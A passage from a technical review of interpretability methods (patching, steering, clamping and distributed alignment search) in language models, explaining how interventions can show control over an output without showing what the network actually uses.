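If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight that pushes against the signal even in ordinary runs, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. Of 81 later directions, 68 followed the linear pattern, and 52 of those were counterweights. A component that switched on only after the signal disappeared would instead have stayed flat and then risen. The line, fitted at three values of λ, predicted the response at two values in between with a median error of 9% of the response range. This supports a gradual response within the natural range, but Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task in these models, and the response levels off at more extreme values.

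Their scale also shows that ablation can itself create an extreme state. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 12 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 11, so the neuron's normal value on the true statement is 1 below it. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 11 below the midpoint, which corresponds to λ = 11 and makes the signal eleven times as strong instead of removing it.

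Self-repair may matter less in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) compared Pythia models on the name task by removing heads with similarly sized direct contributions to the logit difference.

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with other heads' responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
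| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smaller model, removing heads that contributed 0.80 slightly improved the score, so someone running an ablation study could have concluded that the heads were useless or even harmful. Much of the compensation came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name the model is about to predict, and lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. In undamaged runs, these heads reduced the logit difference by an amount equal to 25% of its final value in the smaller model but only 5% in the larger one, so the larger model had less suppression to remove. The larger model could still compensate for damage, since blocking the compensating responses made the damage noticeably worse.

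An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is therefore only weak evidence that the network does not use the target. This weakens the evidence from patching the whole of MLP layer 8 in GPT-2 small, since later heads could have compensated for the change. But compensation cannot explain why, in ordinary runs, the layer's output along the position direction hardly depended on the order of the names.

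## What steering and clamping show about use

A patch moves an activation along a direction only as far as two real inputs differ along it. Steering and clamping have no such limit because the researcher chooses the strength. They can show that a direction controls the output, but as the strength increases, the result becomes weaker evidence about what the network uses on real inputs.

### Strength and context

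In the landmark network, steering raised the Colosseum state's value along v to 3 and clamping raised it to 4, although real prompts produce only 2 and −2. Steering also adds the same vector whatever the context. The Eiffel Tower state already has the higher value, 2, and adding the vector would move that state to (5, 5), with a value of 7. In language models, researchers often add the vector at every token, including words unrelated to the concept.

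Clamping takes the original value into account but ignores the rest of the context. For a single sparse-autoencoder feature with direction d and natural weight z, the edit given earlier reduces to

h′ = h + (c − z)d

where c is the clamped value. Clamping is therefore steering with a strength of c − z. Most features have a weight of zero on most inputs, so the strength is usually c itself. Suppose a feature has a weight of about 4 when it is active. Clamping it at 4 hardly changes the tokens where it is active but adds 4d everywhere else. Clamping it at 40 adds about 36d where it is active and 40d elsewhere. Even the milder clamp can create an unnatural state, because features that usually accompany this one stay at zero.

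Some experiments need high strengths to work. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents a number partly by its positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 numbers. To replace one sum with another, they moved the activation to the new number's position on each circle and made the radius ten times its natural size. They acknowledge that needing such a high strength suggests these features alone may not fully override later computation.

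### Steered states that no prompt produces

A steered activation is almost never exactly equal to one that a real prompt produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved this for transformers. They write the steered activation at token i as

r̃_i = F(r̃_<i, s_i) + λv

where F computes an activation from the token s_i and the activations at earlier tokens, v is the steering vector, and λ is its strength. A map is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The question is whether the map from prompts to activations reaches r̃_i.

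If v is random, the probability that any prompt produces r̃_i at any position is zero. The same is true if v is a mean-difference vector, a common choice for steering. A researcher can choose a v that makes the steered activation equal another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs will then almost surely differ at the next token.

The proofs treat the squared distance between the steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. So if the two activations differ for at least one choice of weights, the probability that they match is zero. Because the set of possible prompts is countable, the probability that the steered activation matches any other prompt's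 activation is also zero.

Several assumptions limit the result. The network's nonlinear functions must be real-analytic, which includes GELU but not ReLU. Its weights must have started from an ordinary random distribution and been trained for a finite number of steps. The proofs also treat activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. For mean-difference vectors, each of the two sets of prompts must have at least two members, the prompts must not all have the same length, and no position may hold the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues believe that all practical sets meet the conditions on length and tokens. The condition on tokens, taken literally, fails for chat models that begin every prompt with the same special token. The theorem may well still hold for these models, because the proof uses this condition only to rule out coincidences.

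A steered state that no prompt produces may still be close to states that prompts do produce. If natural activations were the whole numbers, adding 0.000001 to one of them would give a value outside the set, just as adding 0.37 would. The theorems likewise apply at any nonzero steering strength, however small. They also don't cover how later layers respond, so they cannot show that steering works through a dormant pathway. A steered state could be very close to a natural state without matching any, and still produce its effect through the natural mechanism. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states are to natural ones to future work.

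In three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, they tried to recover prompts from activations using a search that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one whose activation matches. The search recovered prompts from natural activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The steered activations were far from those of any token. When the search had to choose the nearest token anyway, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. So steering had not turned one prompt's state into another's, at least among prompts of the same length. But a steered state can be closest to its own prompt and still be unnatural, since there may be no natural states at all in the steering direction.

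### Straight lines and curved paths

Steering usually moves an activation in a straight line, while natural activations may lie along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. They had the model answer simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve.

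Probability shifted steadily through neighbouring answers along the curve, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring answers and sometimes went mostly to unrelated tokens. The geometry would suggest this, because if the weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between two days three steps apart would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, where there are no weekdays.

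Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance between the outputs and those of the unmodified model, summed over the whole path. This total was 2.8 times as large on average for straight paths.

| Task | Distance along the straight line | Distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar difference in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its predictions came to match that distribution. They then steered from activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. By the time the predictions had a mean of 500, straight-line steering had made them much too spread out, while following the curve kept the spread closer to the original. But the predictions also widened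 without steering when the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An unintended output therefore does not by itself show that the internal state was unnatural.

The advantage of curved paths also depends on how researchers find the curve. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned paths from the model's output probabilities on the same four tasks. Their paths gave more natural outputs than earlier methods on weekdays and months, but less natural ones on letters and ages. They claim only that a useful approximation of a smooth surface of activations can be learned, not that a true one exists.

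A fitted curve can itself pass through states that real inputs do not produce. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B on 49,678 short web excerpts, each ending in a weekday. The preceding text mostly moved the activations of all seven weekdays together. After they subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters. The scatter within a cluster was 0.23 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart, so the arcs between clusters were largely empty.

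Gupta and colleagues also found that the output changed smoothly along the curve only when they steered at a layer close to the output. When they steered at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays. Weekdays are discrete, so this result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour. But it does show that a smooth change in output along a fitted curve does not establish that the points on the curve are natural.

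Even a circle that exists in the activations need not be part of the calculation. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating around a circle of months. At the last token, the answer started to emerge at layer 18, but probes could not reliably find the circle there until layers 22 to 25. Steering along the circle at layer 28 therefore changes an answer that the model has already worked out, and does not show how the model reached it.

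### Output quality at higher strengths

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the effect of strength in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each question, they took two matching answers, one that expressed a concept and one that expressed its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

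Preference measures how strongly the model favours the concept, and utility measures how likely the model is to give either of the two sensible answers. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at low steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to activations leaving the region where natural ones lie. Their formula fits the curves well, but they assume that stronger steering moves activations further from this region and makes them harder for later layers to decode, so the fit is compatible with their explanation but doesn't confirm it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) provides better support, using simulated activations whose curvature the researchers could set. Straight-line steering broke down as curvature and steering strength increased, while a curved method remained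 stable.

But steering can reduce quality without taking the model into a strange state, because even a natural state would cause errors in the wrong context. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that, for a well-trained model and small strengths, the leading change in prediction error is proportional to the square of the strength and cannot be negative. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. The unmodified model already predicts its training text about as well as it can, so a fixed push in every context can only make its predictions worse on average.

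Steering can also do damage through attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering the queries, the vectors that attention heads use to select tokens, redirects attention, and that this redirection underlies the loss of quality.

The damage can be small. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), ordinary steering raised mean perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, only from 2.27 to 2.48. But low perplexity does not always mean good text. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strong steering made some models repeat a word such as "contentment", which gave low perplexity because repetition is easy to predict. Qwen2.5 instead switched into Chinese, with a perplexity above 2,400. Poor output is a reason to suspect an unnatural state, but a state can be unnatural even when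 the output is fluent. In the ReLU circuit described earlier, an unused unit produced the same score as a natural state would have.

### When steering fails

How well steering works depends heavily on the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector.

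Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared distance between the two groups' means by the total variance within the groups:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here μ is the difference between the means, and each trace is one group's variance summed over all dimensions. They measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference against steering strength. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. In synthetic data with a known concept direction, the ratio was also high when the steering vector lay close to that direction.

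These correlations suggest that directions along which real inputs clearly differ also tend to affect the output, which makes it less likely that steering generally works through dormant directions. The correlations are not evidence about any particular vector, since a disconnected direction can separate two groups perfectly. Bhattarai and Alhanai also point out that an unknown third factor could cause both separation and steerability.

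If the two groups hardly differ along a dormant direction, their mean-difference vector contains little of it. This gives some protection against dormant directions, but high steering strengths weaken it. If the means differ by 0.1 along a dormant direction, steering moves the activation along it by 0.1 at strength 1 and by 1.5 at strength 15.

Failed steering is also weak evidence about what a network uses. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering vectors scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with the 87.9 that prompting achieved with Llama-3.1-8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. The model could imitate these people, but adding a single vector did not make it do so. The relevant information may not lie along one direction, or it may have to come from the context.

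### Random directions of equal size

If a random vector of the same length as the steering vector has the same effect, the effect comes from disturbing the network, not from the chosen direction. Gupta and colleagues included this control when they tested whether positions between weekdays on a circle in the model's activations represent the time of day. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the activation at the weekday. Moving halfway to a neighbouring day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, and a random push of the same length changed it by less than 0.03 hours. A push of that length along the natural difference between "late" and "early", with the part along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

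This is good evidence that the size of the push did not cause the effect. It also shows that a natural difference in activations can be irrelevant to the output. Adding a time of day to a sentence shifted activations slightly around the circle, but non-temporal phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

Other random controls give similar results. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane. Replacing one of the plane's two directions with a random one made control noticeably worse in most models. When both directions were random, rotation did not control refusal, with the partial exception of Qwen2.5-3B, whose behaviour changed erratically. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) removed the components shared by several steering vectors for self-reported risk-taking, which abolished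 the vectors' effect. Removing the same number of random dimensions left 99% of the effect.

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors cannot rule out that it works through a dormant pathway, one that real inputs never use. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√4,096, or 1.6% of its length, along any given direction. A steering vector that points partly along a dormant direction would therefore easily change the output more than random vectors do, and so pass the control.

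### Which components carry the effect

A more direct approach is to trace which parts of the network carry the effect of steering and check whether natural prompts use the same parts. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this effect for refusal in models with two to eight billion parameters. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Keeping the most important 8% to 11% of connections at their steered values, and resetting the rest to their unsteered values, was enough to recover 85% of the effect.

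Cheng and colleagues repeated this in two of the models with steering vectors from three different methods. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. Most of the effect passed through what attention heads copied from other tokens. Holding fixed which tokens the heads attended to reduced steering success by only about 9%, while holding the copied content fixed reduced it by 64%.

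The overlap is much too large to be chance, since two random circuits that each contain 10% of the connections would overlap by about 10%. But all three vectors could be engaging the natural refusal mechanism, or they could all be reaching the same route that ordinary refusals do not use. Researchers would have to trace unsteered refusals of harmful requests in the same way and compare the circuits to tell which explanation is right. Cheng and colleagues' main results do not include this comparison.

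### From control towards use

Keeping a steered value within its natural range removes the most obvious source of false evidence, but it does not make the whole state natural. Suppose again that the landmark network has a dormant unit that activates when the second number exceeds 2. Steering the Colosseum state along v reaches this threshold at a strength of 3.75. The value along v is then 1.75, which is within the range of −2 to 2 that real prompts produce.

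An effect that grows gradually with steering strength is less likely to come from a unit that suddenly switches on, but in a linear network it can still come from a dormant direction. In the three-unit network, steering by a small amount s along the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds √2 × s to the output, entirely through the unit that is silent on real inputs. A sudden change doesn't always indicate a dormant pathway either, since Gupta and colleagues saw rapid changes when they moved between two natural weekday states.

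Comparing the steered response with natural variation along the same direction is more informative. Researchers can measure how much the output changes per unit of v across real inputs, then check whether steering within that range has the same effect. The three-unit network passes even this test, because its output also changes by √2 per unit across real inputs. As with patching, this depends on the silent unit's output weight of 2. With a weight of 1, steering would change the output by 0.71 per unit, compared with 1.41 across real inputs. Such an exact match would be a coincidence unless someone chose the direction for its effect. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because if several directions carry the same information, they all change together on real inputs, and steering only one will have a smaller effect even if the network reads it.

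The best evidence combines steering with experiments that do not depend on its strength. Feucht and colleagues steered the number circles with pushes ten times the natural size, which would be weak evidence on its own. But they also patched activations from sums such as "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model gave the month that matched the sum about as often as it answered such questions correctly without intervention. They then found 28 neurons in layer 18 that wrote to the same circles and whose activity followed the sum in ordinary runs, which is evidence about the unmodified model that steering alone could not provide.

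## How training a direction for effect inflates its effect

DAS uses training to find the direction of a push, whereas in steering the researcher chooses its size. Patching along a trained direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state at the same place, which is strange because the whole state includes that direction. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) ranked interpretability methods on 29 linguistic tasks, and DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens and how much of the extra effect comes from the training objective.

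### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ = h_A − h_B be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference. Patching along a unit vector v adds (v·Δ)v to h_B. If the network responds roughly linearly, any small change to the activation moves the logit difference by the dot product of that change with w. So

effect of patching along v = (w·v)(v·Δ)

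effect of whole-state patching = w·Δ

Here w·v measures how strongly the output responds to v, and v·Δ measures how far the two runs differ along it. Now take a full set of directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another. Their patches add up to Δ, which gives

w·Δ = (w·v₁)(v₁·Δ) + (w·v₂)(v₂·Δ) + …

The separate effects therefore sum to the whole-state effect. One of them can exceed the total only if the rest sum to a negative number, meaning patching the rest would move the output in the opposite direction.

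An activation with two numbers is enough to show this. Suppose the runs differ only in the first number, so Δ = (1, 0).

| What the patch replaces | Change in the state | Effect if w = (1, 1) | Effect if w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Along (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 | 0.354 |
| Along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 | −0.354 |
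| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | −0.5 |

When w = (1, 1), the output responds equally to both numbers, and whole-state patching has an effect of 1. The best direction, (0.924, 0.383), lies halfway between Δ and w and has an effect of 1.207. Patching along it copies slightly less of the real difference, but also raises the second number by 0.354, although that number is the same in both runs. Patching along the direction at right angles to it lowers the second number by 0.354 and has an effect of −0.207. Whole-state patching makes both changes to the second number, so they cancel. The negative effect arises only because the second patch lowers a number that the input doesn't change, and the network contains no mechanism that opposes the first direction.

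When w = (0, 1), the first number is disconnected and the second is dormant. Whole-state patching does nothing, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5. This is the case that Makelov and colleagues described, and it is one end of a continuous range. Let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let φ be the angle from Δ to v, measured towards w. Then

effect of patching along v = ‖w‖‖Δ‖ cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½‖w‖‖Δ‖ (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

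The effect is largest at φ = θ/2. Dividing by the whole-state effect, ‖w‖‖Δ‖ cos θ, gives

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.21 at 45°, 1.5 at 60°, 3.4 at 80° and 6.2 at 85°. Patching along Δ (φ = 0) or along w (φ = θ) gives a ratio of exactly 1, and only directions between them give a larger one.

### What the training objective selects

A trained direction v has to work on many pairs of prompts, so training depends on its average effect. To first order, this average is v·Mv, where the matrix M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The average effect of any direction lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, and the whole-state effect is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The network and the prompts fix this range, so training can only change where in the range the effect falls.

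The top of the range doesn't always exceed the whole-state effect. Suppose one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1). Whole-state patching has an average effect of 1, but every single direction has an average effect of ½, because its effects on the two pairs always sum to 1.

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so a patch can lower it by moving the output further than the other run's own activation would. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises a patch for having more or less than a chosen effect. They proved that an objective that always improves with a larger average effect selects the top of the range, and they checked their first-order theorems with the proof checker Lean. Cross-entropy differs slightly from such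 an objective, so experiments are needed to find how close it comes to the top.

### At the last state before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks, including the name task, grammatical agreement, sentiment and facts about cities. They began with the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token. Only a normalisation and the conversion into token scores follow, so patching the whole state there reproduces the other run's output exactly. The effect of this patch is therefore the total effect of replacing the input, which they call T, and any effect larger than T must be an excess.

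In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task, a search found some direction with an effect reliably above T. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of these. Its median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then kept the same starting directions and changed only the loss, to a squared error with T as the target. The median distance from T was 3.0%, which is strong evidence that the objective causes the excess.

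One task uses film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model should complete with "great". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one trained direction from a negative review moved the logit difference towards "terrible" by 2.98 T, about three times as far as replacing the review itself did.

The geometry predicted these results well. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the activation and the direction the output reads was 79.7°, and the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 T at this angle. Across models, the predicted maximum differed from the measured one by a median of 2.1% to 5.6%. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which fits the linear approximation less well because it compresses large token scores. Even in unmodified models, then, most of the natural change in the last state is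 nearly at right angles to the direction the output reads, which is close to the disconnected-plus-dormant case.

The exceptions also fit the explanation. Of the 28 combinations in which the direction trained with cross-entropy did not exceed T although some direction could, 27 came from one family of tasks. In these tasks, the patch was always supposed to make the answer "ever" less likely, but the models already gave it a probability of only 0.3% to 0.6%. When a wrong answer's score drops, cross-entropy falls at a rate equal to that answer's probability. Lowering the score of "ever" would therefore have hardly reduced the loss, even though it would have greatly increased the logit difference, so training made little use of it.

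A second difference between the prompts could have pushed the output the other way and made T too small, which would create a false excess. CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, change the noun as well as its number, from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that changed only the number, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations.

Testing on unseen prompts did not remove the excess either. On templates of the two-name task left out of training, DAS exceeded T in all thirteen models tested. Testing on held-out prompts can detect a direction that has memorised particular names or facts, which was Wu and colleagues' objection to training on a single pair, but it cannot detect a shift that works equally well on every prompt. When the test prompts had a different grammatical construction or a different sentiment template, the excess often disappeared, but mainly because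 no direction reliably exceeded T there any more.

The excess persisted with larger subspaces and sometimes appeared only with them. In the name task with twenty names, a single DAS direction had an effect of only about 0.2 T, much as in the example where no single direction could work for both pairs. With sixteen dimensions, the effect of DAS exceeded T in every model.

The problem also doesn't shrink in larger models. Within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the largest possible effect of one direction, measured in units of T, grew by a median of 24% to 41% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes. The DAS effect grew by 16% to 29%. Most of the growth came at the largest size, but in two of the families the largest model also differed from the smaller ones in other ways, so size may not be the only cause.

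### Inside the network

Earlier in the network, the output also depends on other token positions, so we should compare the direction's effect with that of patching the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of whole-state patching in six models with up to about one billion parameters, at 18,221 places that the change in the prompt could reach. Each place was one region of the sentence, such as the verb, at one layer.

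DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these places (90%), by a median of 0.14 T. The same was true at 1,322 of 1,352 places in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which they tested on only three tasks.

Patching a place alone would understate its role if it matters only in combination with another place. For a stricter comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each place together with one other region of the same layer and measured how much the place added. They then compared the DAS effect with either this added effect or the effect of the place alone, whichever was larger. The DAS effect was still larger at 15,998 places.

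At 4,300 places, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect even in its best context, but patching along the DAS direction changed the output. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T and 90% below 0.43 T. Someone who took any significant effect as evidence of use would still have concluded that the network relies on all 4,300 places for these tasks.

#### How attention carries the excess

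Much of the excess arises because the patch changes where later attention heads attend. Let a be the gradient of a head's attention score for the patched position. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ, while patching along v changes it by (a·v)(v·Δ), as in the earlier formulas with a in place of w. If the head doesn't read the difference between the prompts, a·Δ = 0, so whole-state patching leaves the score unchanged. But patching along a direction halfway between a and Δ can still raise it by half the product of their lengths.

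A moderate rise in an attention score can greatly increase the attention weight, because the weight depends exponentially on the score. If a head gives a position 1% of its attention, raising that position's score by 4.6 multiplies the odds by about 100 and brings the weight to about 50%. The head then copies information from a position that would otherwise contribute almost nothing to its output.

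In the film-review task, patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output by 0.09 T, while patching the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the effect of the DAS direction fell to 0.09 T.

Across all places in the six models, holding attention fixed removed 39% of the total DAS effect but only 10% of the total whole-state effect. It removed 58% of the amount by which the DAS effect exceeded the whole-state effect, and 75% of the DAS effect at the 4,300 places where whole-state patching showed none. A connection that is weak under whole-state patching but strong under a trained patch behaves like a dormant pathway. Since (v·Δ)v is never longer than Δ, the trained patch can activate this pathway without being unusually large, and a check that looked only for oversized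 changes would miss it.

The first-order theory works less well here than at the last state. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. The formula for attention scores was also no better than simple measures, such as the size of the activation change, at predicting where the effect would depend on attention. The theory explains how training a direction can inflate its effect, but the evidence that it does comes from the direct comparisons, which don't rely on a linear approximation.

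#### Changing the target

Training a direction to minimize the squared error from T can still inflate its effect inside the network, because most places normally contribute only part of T. With this loss, the effects of DAS exceeded those of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, compared with 0.11 T under cross-entropy. Training to match the other run's full output distribution also produced effects where whole-state patching had none. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the whole-state effect at each place as the target for the squared error, the trained effects stayed close to it.

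A direction's effect can be inflated without training. Outside the name task, the average difference between the two classes of activation had 0.88 times the total whole-state effect, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect, although it was not chosen by training. The inflation therefore comes from the direction itself, and training for a larger effect reliably finds such directions.

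### What the CausalGym ranking measured

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already noticed that DAS had an advantage, because it was the only method they compared that was trained using the intervention's effect on the output. They therefore repeated each task with two arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", as the answers. If DAS could produce these answers just as easily as the real ones, its high score would reflect its flexibility more than anything in the model. They defined a method's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on this control task.

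Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by those for whole-state patching. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740. DAS mostly lost this advantage on selectivity, where its median was higher than that of whole-state patching in only the two smallest of the nine models.

The released code also had an error that swapped the token positions of the two prompts, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected it and reran those tasks in five small Pythia models. The score for the average difference between classes rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, close to the theoretical ratio of 1 for a direction along Δ. The DAS score remained 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score, so the error does not explain its lead.

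DAS might still have scored higher because it found better places to patch. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's results for six models and measured whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. DAS outscored whole-state patching there by slightly more than its lead in the ranking, so the lead is not evidence that DAS locates concepts more accurately.

Some conclusions from the benchmark pass this comparison. In one task, the model completes "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught" with "any", but prefers "some" if the first word is "The". Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had concluded that Pythia-1B passes this information from the first word to "that", then to "has", and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching had its largest effects at the same words in the same order. But DAS also gave an effect of 1.1 T to 1.4 T at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where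 whole-state patching gave at most 0.06 T. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97% of that effect. A researcher who relied on DAS alone would have thought the model was still using the information at the first word, when it had already moved it elsewhere.

Benchmarks that score accuracy can hide the excess effect without removing it. An inflated direction can't score higher than whole-state patching if whole-state patching already changes every answer, but it can if whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong. This happened at 8,800 of the 16,489 places where DAS had the larger effect. Preferring accuracy to the logit difference, as Wu and colleagues do, therefore rules out directions that never change the answer but doesn't protect against inflation.

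### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside whole-state patching at the same place:

1. Measure the whole-state effect in its best context, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the network.
3. If the learned effect is above zero but the whole-state effect isn't, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

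They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. For each place, the check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients, and it works for directions found by any method. The table shows the check's results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all effects in units of T. The last row comes from a different template, about how a patient felt after hearing a doctor say "vaccination".

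| Place | DAS effect | Whole-state effect in best context | Ratio | DAS effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | – | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | – | 0.43 |

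Fixing attention can't replace the comparison with whole-state patching. At "very", hardly any of the direction's effect depends on attention, yet patching the whole state there has no reliable effect.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a misleading direction whose effect is the right size. In the three-unit network, patching along the suspect direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gave the same output as patching all three units. The ratio is 1, so the check does not flag the direction, even though its effect depends on a unit that is silent on real inputs. Training with a squared error to match the whole-state effect could also select this direction, because it matches that effect on every pair of inputs. Such training removes the inflation, but the direction it finds may still act through a dormant pathway.

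The check would have caught the learned direction in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It would also have flagged the one in the residual stream, although other evidence links that direction to the position signal. So a ratio above 1 is a reason to discount the excess, but not to reject the direction.

Whole-state patching has weaknesses as a reference. It measures only a net effect, so it would show nothing where two signals cancelled. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the last token of each region and combined at most two regions, so they would miss an effect that depends on more tokens or regions. Whole-state patching can also overshoot. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and verb of a film review at layer 14 or 15 changed the output by about 120% of T, because the patched run mixed states from two different reviews. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only base models, which lack the further training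 that turns a language model into an assistant.

### When the map is more flexible than a rotation

DAS can only rotate the activation before swapping coordinates. If a network stores a variable in a curved or otherwise nonlinear form, there may be no rotation that isolates it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined replacing the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function φ, which they call an alignment map. The researcher applies φ to both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, and applies φ⁻¹ to the result.

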